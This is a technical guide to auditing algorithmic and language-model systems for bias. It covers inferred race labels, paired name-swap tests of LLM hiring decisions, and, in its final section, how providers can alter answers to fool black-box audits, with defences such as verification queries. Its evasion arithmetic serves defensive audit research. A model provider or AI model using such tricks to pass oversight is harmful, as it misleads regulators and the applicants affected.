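*STRATA* (2025) cites an overall error rate of 15.1% for BISG on Florida voters, but error rates for particular groups can be much higher. Xin and colleagues applied BIFSG to 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. The method classified 81% of them correctly but labelled 32% of the Black voters as white.

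Marriage causes another error, because when a woman takes her husband's surname, the name indicates his race, not necessarily hers. Dasanaike found that BIFSG correctly classified 65% of Asian men but 55% of Asian women, and 86% of Hispanic men but 79% of Hispanic women. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one, using the earlier surname raised the share classified correctly from 11% to 51%. These errors matter for any audit that combines race with sex. In the voter data, they nearly doubled the estimated gender gap in party preference among Asian voters, even with a method designed to correct for BISG's errors.

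### How wrong labels change the measured gap

Random errors in group labels shrink the measured gap in approval rates. If the bank's auditor mislabels a random 20% of each group, the people labelled A consist of 800 from group A, of whom the bank approved 480, and 200 from group B, of whom it approved 90. Their approval rate is 57%, and the same calculation gives 48% for the people labelled B. The measured gap falls from 15 points to 9, and the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

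But errors in inferred race are rarely random, because they depend on where people live, and the decision may depend on that too. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two neighbourhoods. In North, 70 belong to group A and 30 to group B, and in South the numbers are reversed. An auditor who knows only the neighbourhoods labels everyone in North as A and everyone in South as B. The first two lending policies below come from *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018). In the third, which is invented, the bank favours South over North but favours group A within each neighbourhood.

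| Approval rates in North (A, B) | Approval rates in South (A, B) | True gap, A minus B | Gap using labels | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| 50%, 20% | 90%, 60% | 14 points | −28 points | −11 points |

The labels inflate the gap under the first two policies and reverse it under the third, where the bank appears to favour group B.

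The last column uses a method proposed by Chen and colleagues, which counts each person in North as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B. This avoids forcing uncertain cases into one group. The method gives the right answer if the bank treats neighbours alike regardless of group, as in the first row. If the bank favours group A among neighbours, the method understates group A's advantage, so it is least reliable when the kind of discrimination the auditor is looking for is present. In real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that fixed labels generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the confidence required to assign a label, while the probability method tended to understate it.

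Errors in inferred race can also shrink and inflate an estimated gap at the same time. Using self-reported race, Xin and colleagues found that Black voters in North Carolina faced car insurance premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did. Mixing up the groups would by itself have cut this gap to $1.71, but the estimate using inferred race was $3.42 because both the errors and the premiums were related to location. For Hispanic voters, the estimate fell slightly, from $3.55 to $3.32. The premiums were averages for a standard driver of a given age and sex in each postal area, so location mattered more than it would in data on individual customers.

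### When to report a range

According to Xin and colleagues, Kallus and colleagues showed in 2022 that when an auditor knows group membership only through proxies, the data are generally consistent with a range of disparities. The auditor can calculate that range. Under the third policy in the table, the bank approves 41 applicants in North and 69 in South. The auditor knows how many people from each group applied in each neighbourhood, but not which of them got loans. Of the 41 approvals in North, anywhere from 0 to 30 could have gone to group B. Of the 69 in South, at least 39 must have gone to group B, because only 30 people from group A applied there. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 32 percentage points in group A's favour to 88 in group B's.

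That range is too wide to show which group did better. It narrows when the proxy separates the groups well. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group and the approval totals stayed the same, group B would be ahead by 18 to 38 points. Even then, the range is reliable only if the assumed group shares are accurate. Census figures describe residents, and loan applicants may be a different mix.

An auditor can reasonably report a single figure for a disparity if they can check the inferred labels against self-reported ones for a sample of the same applicants. Otherwise, a range is safer, especially when a penalty depends on the result. US regulators used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and the case became controversial partly because later studies suggested that the method overstates disparities.

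### What an audit with missing labels should disclose

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied how missing demographic labels affect an audit's recommendations. Tomar took US census survey data that recorded everyone's race and sex, then hid some of those labels. Each simulated audit compared five ways of training or adjusting a model and recommended one.

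Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label present but a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) changed it more often, in 54%. With no labels at all, the recommendation changed in 60% of comparisons, but some of the methods then produced identical models and an alphabetical rule chose between them. Counting identical models as one lowered the figure to 44%.

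The study offers limited reassurance because Tomar hid the labels only while building and adjusting the models, and used the full set to measure the gaps. It therefore doesn't show how far missing labels would distort a measured disparity. The reruns also drew different samples of people, which made their recommendations vary more.

Tomar proposes nine disclosures:

| The audit report should state | This helps readers avoid |
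|---|---|
| Every method the audit could have recommended | Mistaking a different list of options for a real effect |
| The selection rule, including accuracy limits and tie-breaks | Reading a recommendation without knowing how the auditor reached it |
| Which methods produce identical predictions | Treating a renamed model as a new one |
| How much the results vary between random seeds when all labels are present | Blaming missing labels for ordinary variation |
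| How many labels were available and how many people had none | Taking the auditor's word for it |
| Whether some groups lost more labels than others | Assuming the loss was even |
| Gaps for combinations of attributes, alongside each attribute alone | Missing harm to a subgroup behind an overall improvement |
| Accuracy for the worst-served group, alongside overall accuracy | Mistaking a loss for everyone for harm to one group |
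| Which group is worst served, and how often that changes between runs | Treating an unstable result as settled |

New York City's hiring law already requires some of this information, including the number of people whose category is unknown. An auditor who infers labels should also report the method and its error rate for each group, which are not on Tomar's list.

### EU rules on sensitive data

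EU data protection law generally prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. A bias audit may need exactly this data. (Sex and age are not special categories, so an audit that compares men with women doesn't face the same obstacle.)

Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally created an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who could process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, deleted that paragraph and put a broader exception in a new Article 4a. This also covers deployers, meaning organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. All of them must meet six conditions:

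- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect the data, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
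- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

Read literally, the ban on access by other parties stops a bank from using this exception to give outside auditors a table of decisions labelled by ethnicity, so they would have to rely on totals the bank computed. The deletion rule may also leave nothing for a later auditor to check.

The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* gives February 2, 2025, when the chapter containing the new article began to apply, but a deployer could hardly have relied on the broader exception before it existed. The duty to examine data for bias applies from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August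 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Providers can use the exception now to prepare for this duty.

The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies asked for a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards while the change was still a proposal. The disability-rights organisation EDF (2026) objected that the proposal made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users of AI. The final text partly supports this objection, since it states that the extension to deployers and other systems creates no obligation to look for bias.

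### Computing group rates without seeing the labels

An auditor can sometimes get group totals without anyone seeing which group any individual belongs to. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) describes a statistical method that estimates each group's share of the approved and refused applicants without classifying individuals. Other approaches use people's real answers about their group and protect them with cryptography or random noise.

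In *secret sharing*, each applicant's device splits their answer into two numbers that look random on their own. Suppose 1 means group B and 0 means group A, and three approved applicants have the answers 1, 0 and 1. The devices send 412, 87 and 903 to one server, and 589, 913 and 98 to another. Each pair adds up to the true answer if we ignore the thousands. For example, 412 + 589 = 1,001, which counts as 1. The servers' totals are 1,402 and 1,600, which add up to 3,002, so two of the approved applicants belong to group B. This method adds no error, but it requires two organisations that won't pool their data, and applicants who answer truthfully.

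*Randomised response* needs no second server. Each applicant privately flips a coin and gives their true group if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and report A for heads and B for tails. On average, a quarter of the answers are false, but nobody else can tell which. At the bank, the auditor would see approval rates of about 56% and 49%, a gap of 7.5 points. Because the auditor knows the error rate, they can work out that the false answers halved the gap, and double it back to 15. This also doubles the uncertainty, so the 95% confidence interval widens from 11–19 points to about 6–24. Restoring the original precision would take four times as many applicants.

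Exact totals can reveal someone's group. If the published number of approvals in group B rises from 450 to 451 after the bank approves one more person, anyone who knows who was approved learns that the person is in group B. *Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to the totals, and less noise means weaker protection. Under a fairly strict setting, changing one person's answer alters the probability of any published result by at most about 11%, and the noise in each count is typically around 14 people. That much noise shifts the approval rate by 1.4 percentage points for a group of 1,000 applicants, but by 47 points for a group of 30, which makes the smaller group's figure useless. A setting ten times weaker would cut the smaller group's error to about 5 points.

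## Testing a system from outside with matched inputs

In a paired test, an auditor submits two inputs that differ only in a signal of a protected attribute, such as the applicant's name, and compares the outputs. Missing group labels aren't a problem, because the auditor writes the inputs and knows which group each one signals. The test requires only black-box access, and it provides direct evidence of different treatment, which a table of past decisions can't provide.

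### From job applications to AI systems

Paired testing began as a way to catch people discriminating. In the 1970s, US housing investigators sent pairs of testers, one Black and one white, to ask about the same flat and report similar incomes. But two testers always differ in more than race, so some researchers turned to written applications, where they could control every word. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2003), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. They assigned typically white or typically Black names to the CVs at random, so the two sets were equally good on average. About one in 10 CVs with white names got a callback, compared with about one in 15 with Black names.

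An employer would have noticed two identical CVs, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each one different CVs and rely on averages. An AI system that handles each query separately has no way to notice, so an auditor can submit the same CV twice and change only the name. The auditor can also run thousands of pairs in a day without wasting a recruiter's time. (If a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, the auditor needs to clear its memory between queries.)

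At the bank in the earlier example, a paired test would go like this:

1. Collect 1,000 realistic loan applications, ideally real ones without the personal details. Some should be borderline, because an application that the bank would approve under any name can't reveal a difference. If they are all borderline, though, the gap will look larger than it is among ordinary applicants.
2. Make two versions of each application that are identical except for the name.
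3. Submit both versions in random order. If the system can give different answers to the same input, submit each version several times.
4. Compare the two decisions within each pair.

The auditor should also submit some identical pairs, to learn how often the answer changes when the input doesn't. If the system reveals its scores, those are worth comparing too, because a name that lowers every score by 0.01 will change few decisions but will show up clearly in the scores.

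### McNemar's test

Suppose the 1,000 pairs give these results.

| | Group B version approved | Group B version refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A version approved** | 485 | 40 |
| **Group A version refused** | 15 | 460 |

In 945 pairs the name made no difference to the decision. The evidence is in the other 55, of which 40 favoured group A and 15 favoured group B. If the name had no effect, each of the 55 would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

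(40 − 15)² ÷ (40 + 15) = 625 ÷ 55 ≈ 11.4

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 1,000 times. The bank approved 525 of the group A versions and 500 of the group B versions, a gap of 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 4 points.

The z-test used earlier to compare recorded outcomes would have missed this gap, because approval rates of 52.5% and 50% among two separate sets of 1,000 applicants give a z of only about 1.1. Most of the uncertainty in that test comes from differences between applicants, which pairing removes because both versions describe the same applicant.

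Detecting a small gap still takes many pairs. If 5.5% of pairs disagree, as here, and the true gap is 2.5 percentage points, the auditor needs about 700 pairs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the true gap is half as large, the auditor needs about 2,800.

Repeated runs of one application don't add pairs. Fifty applications submitted 20 times each are still 50 cases, and treating them as 1,000 would let one odd application count 20 times. The auditor should combine the repeats for each application before testing for a difference.

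McNemar's test also measures only the net effect. If 40 pairs favoured each group, the statistic would be zero, even though the name might have changed the outcome in all 80. If only 10 in 1,000 of the completely identical pairs receive different decisions, random variation can't explain most of the 80, and the auditor should look for a pattern, such as the bank favouring group A for large loans and group B for small ones.

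### How realistic context changed the results

A paired test can mislead if the cases are too simple. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) asked language models whether to interview job candidates. The material included 111 real CVs from information technology, with names that signalled a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. With little else in the prompt, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less, as earlier studies had found.

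Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some runs they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The warnings stayed the same, but gaps of up to 12 points appeared. With details about Meta, the gap between Black and white candidates for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 6 to 9 points when the models answered only yes or no. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when they were also told to accept only the top 10%.

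These figures are averages over the four warnings. The gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and warning. It would have been hard to predict which combinations would produce large gaps, and an auditor who tested only one or two combinations might well have passed every model.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gap, but when they removed it, the gap stayed about the same size. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes experiments by other researchers in which language models given CVs and interview transcripts also rated women and people of colour above white men. An auditor should therefore test for a gap in either direction, since US employment law protects applicants of every race and sex.

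The pymetrics records showed the opposite pattern, with lower recommendation rates for Black applicants. Both findings can be true, partly because the systems are different and partly because a paired test doesn't measure unequal effects. The bank's $20,000 minimum loan would pass any paired test, since it applies to both versions of every application. Similarly, a hiring model could favour Black names and still recommend fewer Black applicants, for example if it marked down employment gaps and these were more common on their CVs.

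Paired tests produce individual cases that anyone can inspect. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates for interview at a rate 10 to 11 percentage points higher than white and male candidates, and its decision on 63 CVs changed with the race or sex signalled. A manager or judge can read the two versions of each of these CVs side by side. The model's written reasoning for these decisions never mentioned race or sex.

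The experiments were still simpler than real hiring. Most prompts had no detailed job description, and Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two sexes. Newer models have replaced the ones they used, so the percentages may be out of date, but the case for testing with realistic prompts doesn't depend on the exact figures.

### What a name, accent or pronoun stands for

A name can suggest age, religion, social class or where someone's parents were born, as well as race or sex. If an auditor uses only one name for each group, the result may reflect something peculiar to that name. Using many names per group and matching them for age and class as far as possible makes the comparison more reliable. Even then, the result is about applicants with names that suggest their group, and a Black applicant named Emily may be treated differently from one named Lakisha.

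Pronouns signal sex more cleanly but rarely appear on a CV, so they are more useful in references or interview transcripts, where an auditor can switch "he" to "she" throughout. The pronoun "they" is harder to interpret, because it may suggest a nonbinary person or a writer who doesn't know the person's sex.

A CV can reveal a candidate's race even without a name. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous CVs. Some versions named Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

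A college also signals prestige and region, so race may not explain a gap between colleges. To limit this problem, Karvonen and Marks chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. Their best evidence required access to the models' internals, which a black-box auditor doesn't have. They used separate data to locate the models' internal signal of race, neutralised it, and found that the gap between the colleges shrank.

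Accents are harder to isolate than names because two people reading the same sentence also differ in pitch, speed and microphone quality. *VIBE* (2026) tested language models that take speech as input, using recordings of real speakers. To check its accent results, it repeated the test on a second collection of recordings with different accents and text. There, the models' responses varied most with accent when they gave advice (average bias score 8.25) and least when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). An audit of the hiring task alone would have missed the larger variation in advice.

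The models' bias rankings were also broadly similar across the two collections (correlation 0.76). This makes it less likely that the choice of text or speakers explains the results. But the second collection had only 24 speakers for several accents, so a few unusual voices could still distort the score for any one accent.

Synthetic voices could let an auditor generate the same sentence in any accent, but the auditor would first have to check that the accents are convincing. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) surveyed people about stock voices sold by ElevenLabs. The researchers played participants voices that were supposed to match their own accent, without telling them so. Everyone who heard the American voices recognised the accent, as did 82% of those who heard the British ones. Only 12% agreed that the "Indian" voices were Indian, and 10% that the "African" voices were African.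 An audit using those voices might miss bias against Indian speakers because the voices didn't sound Indian.

### Auditing Facebook without its cooperation

Global Witness did its investigation of job adverts, mentioned earlier, without Facebook's help. It couldn't submit matched people to Facebook, so it reversed the paired test by buying adverts for different jobs, giving Facebook the same instructions for each, and looking at who saw them. This required only an advertiser's account. Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people who saw an advert, which gave Global Witness its group labels. It doesn't tell them race, so a similar test for race would need a proxy.

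The first test was in the United Kingdom in 2021. The Independent's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising by campaign group* reports that the adverts linked to real vacancies and that the only instruction was to show them to adults in the UK. According to Global Witness, men made up 96% of the audience for the mechanic advert and 75% for the pilot advert, while women made up 95% for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists.

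Global Witness later ran tests in France, the Netherlands and other countries. Overall, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs stereotypically held by men, and women made up 78.6% for jobs stereotypically held by women, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Journalismfund Europe's *Automated discrimination* describes similar results from a team of journalists in France, Germany, Poland, Switzerland and Spain. Facebook showed their adverts for childcare workers almost exclusively to women and those for truck drivers almost exclusively to men. The journalists also saw the effect on Google, though it may have been weaker there.

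Comparing adverts is more informative than looking at any single percentage. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* notes that in India, women made up 39% of the people who saw the psychologist advert. That figure alone doesn't establish a bias towards men, because if only a quarter of the Indian users online at the time were women, the advert reached more women than a random selection would have. In France, the advert for preschool teachers reached almost only women and the one for mechanics almost only men, and no single mix of users could explain both results.

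The tests couldn't show why Facebook delivered the adverts this way. Its algorithm learns from clicks, so users' habits may be part of the cause. Other advertisers may also have paid more to reach women, which would make it more expensive to show them an advert for a mechanic's job. Only someone with access to Meta's systems could separate these causes.

The complainants in the Dutch case didn't need to separate them. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on the case in February 2025, and the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarize its reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then had to refute. The Institute found that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it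 found, and that the company hadn't shown it was doing so. The Institute also said that Facebook must revise the algorithm, according to a CNN story on KVIA.

The French equalities regulator, the Defender of Rights, ruled against Meta's algorithm on October 10, 2025, and called the practice indirect discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). NDTV's longer version of the story, published under the same title, adds that the regulator recommended changes and gave Meta three months to say what it would do. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options.

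Shifting the burden of proof in this way makes outside tests much more useful. Outsiders only have to show that something looks wrong, and the company, which has the data and code, has to explain it.

### The cost of queries

A careful paired test of a language model can require many queries. An auditor who tests two versions of 1,000 applications with three wordings of the prompt, and repeats each query five times, sends 30,000 queries. Providers charge for these and may limit how many a customer can send. A provider may also notice so many nearly identical applications and could then change the model's answers during the audit.

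Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduced the number of queries by choosing the most informative ones. Their method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), starts with a large pool of real texts rather than matched pairs. The auditor already knows which group each text concerns and the correct answer for it. For a hate speech detector, the pool would be online comments that people have already marked as hateful or harmless.

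BAFA measures how well the system ranks comments about each group, using the AUC. This is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen hateful comment about a group a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless comment about the same group. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. If the AUC is 0.90 for comments about one group and 0.76 for comments about another, the gap is 0.14.

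The method then works in rounds:

1. The auditor queries the system on a small sample that is balanced between groups.
2. The auditor trains two small language models to imitate the system. Both must come close to the scores seen so far, but one makes the gap between groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible.
3. The two gaps give a range for the true one. If the range is narrow enough, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint.
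4. Otherwise, the auditor queries the texts on which the two imitations disagree most, and returns to step 2.

Suppose the gap is 0.20 according to one imitation and 0.04 according to the other. Both give the first comment in the pool a score of 0.9, but the first imitation gives the second comment 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. The auditor would probably learn little from the system's score for the first comment, but its score for the second would be inconsistent with at least one of the imitations.

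Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which picks texts at random within each group. The table shows the average number of queries, over 20 runs, that each method needed to bring the error in the estimated gap below a given limit.

| System | Error limit | BAFA | Stratified sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector with deliberate bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 | 41-fold |
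| Hate-speech detector with deliberate bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 | 5.7-fold |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 | 5.1-fold |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 | 1.4-fold |

The 41-fold saving comes from a detector that the researchers had made severely biased, with a gap of about 0.14, by training it on false labels. The results for GPT-4.1-mini are a better guide to ordinary audits. The last row is a weak test, though, because that model's gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who guessed that there was no gap would have been within 0.05 of the truth without sending any queries.

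BAFA saves queries, but the auditor needs the labelled pool (about 50,000 texts in each of these tests), computing power to train the imitations in every round, and the skill to do it. The range in step 3 is reliable only if the imitations can match the system's behaviour. The method best suits a technical team that audits the same system repeatedly under a tight limit on queries. An auditor who wants to test a few hundred CVs once is better off sending them all to the system.

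### What a test from outside can miss

Small changes to a prompt can affect the results more than the attribute under test. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, found that speech models were more sensitive to the language spoken and the order of the answer options than to the speaker's demographic group. An auditor should therefore choose several wordings in advance and report the result for each. A gap that averages 3 points over ten wordings could be zero in nine of them and 30 points in the tenth, which would matter to an employer using the tenth.

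A paired test can detect the effect of an attribute only if the auditor thought to vary it. Karvonen and Marks, for example, didn't test age, disability or pregnancy. Testing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, since five attributes with three values each make 243 profiles and 29,403 possible pairs. Researchers have started to automate the search for biases that nobody suspected, but someone still has to decide which results matter.

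Many auditors test a model on its own, while the people affected deal with a product built around it. A hiring product might include software that extracts text from CVs, hidden instructions to the model, a cutoff score and a recruiter who makes the final choice. Any of these can create or remove a gap. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, a company description was enough to create a gap, which a vendor who tested only the bare model would have missed. Testing the whole product is more realistic, but it won't show which part caused the gap.

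A result also applies only to the version tested. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and an employer can change the model's instructions at any time. The auditor should record the date, version and all settings, keep the inputs, and repeat the test after any important change. If the provider retires the old version, nobody can check the original result.

Finally, a company's terms of service may forbid the test, since many websites ban fake accounts and automated queries, the obvious tools for this work. Researchers who wanted to test hiring websites with fictitious profiles took the question to court, and in 2020 a US federal judge concluded that breaking a website's terms isn't in itself a crime under the federal anti-hacking law. The company can still close the auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract. Getting permission avoids the legal risk, but asking for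 it tells the provider that an audit is coming.

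## What an audit can guarantee if the provider alters its answers

If a provider recognises an audit, it can give the auditor different answers than it gives users, a practice researchers call fairwashing. An auditor with only black-box access can't detect this from the answers alone, because altered answers can look exactly like those of a fair system. The auditor needs either an independent source to compare the answers with or a procedure that makes altering them risky for the provider.

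### What platforms have done

The clearest documented case of a provider altering its answers involves fraud rather than bias. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a search tool meant to help regulators and researchers find fraudulent adverts. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam adverts it found. This made the search results look better without systematic checks on advertisers.

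Other failures may have been accidental. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) mentions two at Facebook. In one, the company gave researchers inconsistent data. In the other, critics of a study on political polarisation found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. An outsider would struggle to tell such mistakes from deliberate alteration, and either can invalidate an audit.

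None of these cases shows a provider changing a model's answers to pass a bias audit. The guarantees below mostly come from mathematical models in which the provider will change any answer to pass. They establish what an auditor can promise without trusting the provider, but not how often providers cheat.

### How few changed answers are enough

Suppose the auditor passes a system if its demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' selection rates, is within some tolerance. Changing one answer moves one group's selection rate by 1 divided by the number of queries about that group. The provider therefore has to change at least this many answers to pass:

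m ≥ (gap − tolerance) × n_min

Here n_min is the number of queries about the smaller group, and m is rounded up to a whole number. Godinot and colleagues give the example of an audit with 400 queries, 200 about each group, and a gap that exceeds the tolerance by 0.01. Each changed answer can reduce the gap by 0.005, so two changes are enough. If only 40 of the 400 queries were about the smaller group, one change would be enough.

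Even if the provider answered honestly, an audit of that size couldn't measure the gap to within one percentage point, so this example is less alarming than it sounds. With selection rates near one half, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points on either side of the estimate. Hiding a larger gap takes more changes, but still not many. If the bank in the earlier example has a true gap of 15 points and the tolerance is 5, it would have to change 20 of the 400 answers.

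### Verification queries

One defence is to include some queries whose true answers the auditor knows from another source. At the bank, these could be real applications from customers who have shown the auditor the bank's decision. If the bank gives the auditor a different answer, something is wrong.

Godinot and colleagues give a formula for the chance of catching at least one altered answer:

P = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

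The auditor sends n queries, k of which are verification queries, and the provider changes m of the answers. The chance that the provider can't tell a verification query from the others is q.

Suppose an auditor uses 20 verification queries, the provider can't recognise any of them (q = 1), and it changes two of 400 answers. Each verification query then has a 99.5% chance of getting an unaltered answer. The chance that all 20 do is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, so the auditor catches the provider only about 10% of the time. If the provider changes 20 answers instead of two, the auditor catches it 64% of the time.

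Verification queries are therefore much better at exposing large alterations than small ones. To have a 95% chance of catching two changed answers, the auditor would need to know the true answers to about 310 of the 400 queries, which would leave little reason to ask the provider. (That figure comes from an exact count, since the formula is an approximation that works when k is much smaller than n.)

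A mismatch proves alteration only if the system always gives the same answer to the same input and hasn't changed in the meantime. With a chatbot, the auditor would first have to repeat some identical queries to see how much the answers vary, as in a paired test.

### Reference data must stay private

An auditor who doesn't know what the system told its users may still know the right answers. For example, the auditor could collect past loans with known outcomes and check how often the bank's answers disagree with those outcomes. If they disagree more often than unaltered answers would, that suggests that the bank altered them.

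Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) proved that this check offers no protection if the provider knows the reference data. Some sets of answers are both fair and consistent with the data; otherwise, the auditor could call the system unfair without running an audit. A provider that knows the data can always send one of those sets. A public dataset may still be useful for measuring an honest provider's bias, but it can't show that the provider is honest.

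Keeping the reference data private helps, but how much depends on the task. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits of models that predict employment from US census data and models that recognise features in photographs of celebrities. Altered answers could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. As the audits grew from 100 to 5,000 queries, the gap a provider could hide without being caught fell to zero for one task, recognising whether someone is smiling. In the other three settings, a provider could still hide some of the gap even in the largest audits.

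Smiles are easy to recognise, so an honest provider's model makes few mistakes and extra disagreement is easy to notice. Employment is harder to predict, so an auditor has to tolerate more disagreement to avoid accusing honest providers. Loan repayment is probably more like employment.

The check also fails if the reference data show no gap between the groups, because the changes that make the provider's answers look fair then also bring them closer to the reference data.

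### How far a system can drift after passing

Even if every answer in the audit was genuine, the provider can replace the model the next day. The auditor could catch a careless provider by sending the same queries again, but this would not detect a new model that gives the old answers to those queries and different answers to everyone else's queries.

A result from August 2026 puts a number on this risk. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a fixed population of cases, of which the auditor checks B. They prove that the gap between groups can later grow by at least:

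(N − B) ÷ s_max

Here s_max is the size of the larger group. N is the number of decisions the provider could reverse to widen the gap, meaning refusals in the favoured group and approvals in the other.

At the bank, 400 people in group A were refused and 450 in group B were approved, so N is 850. If the auditor checks 100 of the 2,000 applications, the gap can grow by 750 ÷ 1,000, or 75 percentage points, from 15 points to 90. If the auditor checks 500, it can still grow by 35 points. These figures assume that the auditor picks the cases that most limit how far the bank can widen the gap. A sample chosen to measure the current gap well limits later changes slightly less. If the auditor must pick equal numbers from both groups and estimate the current gap to within 5 points, the gap can grow by 79 points after 100 checks instead of 75.

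The bound is so high because it allows the new model to answer unaudited cases in any way. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied models flexible enough to fit any data. An auditor of such a model can't infer the answer for one applicant from the answer for another, and they proved that no way of choosing queries constrains later changes better than random sampling. A simple model has less freedom because the same few weights determine every decision.

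In Verma and colleagues' experiments, the drift was much smaller than the worst case. A simple model trained on the COMPAS data could drift very little once the auditor had checked about 50 cases. The worst-case bound therefore doesn't predict well how a typical lender's model will behave. It does show that a certificate from a one-off audit can't guarantee much about later decisions unless the auditor knows something about the model or keeps checking. Verma and colleagues didn't study repeated audits, which could use new cases each time.

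### Hiding which answers count

A provider can get away with very few changes partly because it knows which answers the auditor will use. Godinot and colleagues' 2026 protocol hides this in three steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases, say 2,000.
2. The provider answers all of them and fixes its answers in a database.
3. The auditor retrieves 400 of the answers, chosen at random, without revealing which ones.

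The third step uses *private information retrieval*. Suppose the database holds four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the second. The auditor writes the list 0, 1, 0, 0 and encrypts it. The provider multiplies each item on the list by the matching answer and adds the products, which gives 0, the second answer. The provider can do this arithmetic on the encrypted list without being able to read the list or the result. For a small database, each retrieval takes about a thousandth of a second.

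Godinot and colleagues calculated how this would affect a provider trying to hide half of its gap. The table shows the chance of catching the provider with 20 verification queries if it has a one-in-five chance of recognising each.

| Data and groups compared | Gap to hide | Ordinary audit | Hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 8.2 points | 37% | 60% |
| COMPAS, by sex | 7.4 points | 21% | 37% |
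| Credit card default, by sex | 1.4 points | 9% | 17% |
| Hate speech detection, by language | 0.4 points | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The detection rates roughly double because the provider, not knowing which answers will count, removes the whole gap to be safe. But the calculation gives a number of changes that makes passing likely, and Godinot and colleagues don't prove that a provider needs that many. A provider content with about an even chance of passing could remove only half the gap. It would then change about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, so the verification queries would catch it no more often.

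The provider has to answer the whole candidate set and run the retrieval software, but it doesn't have to change its model or reveal more answers than in an ordinary audit. A regulator would probably have to require providers to take part. Because the provider can see the candidate set, the protocol can't stop it from altering its answers across the whole set, so the auditor still needs verification queries. The protocol also guarantees nothing about people unlike those in the set.

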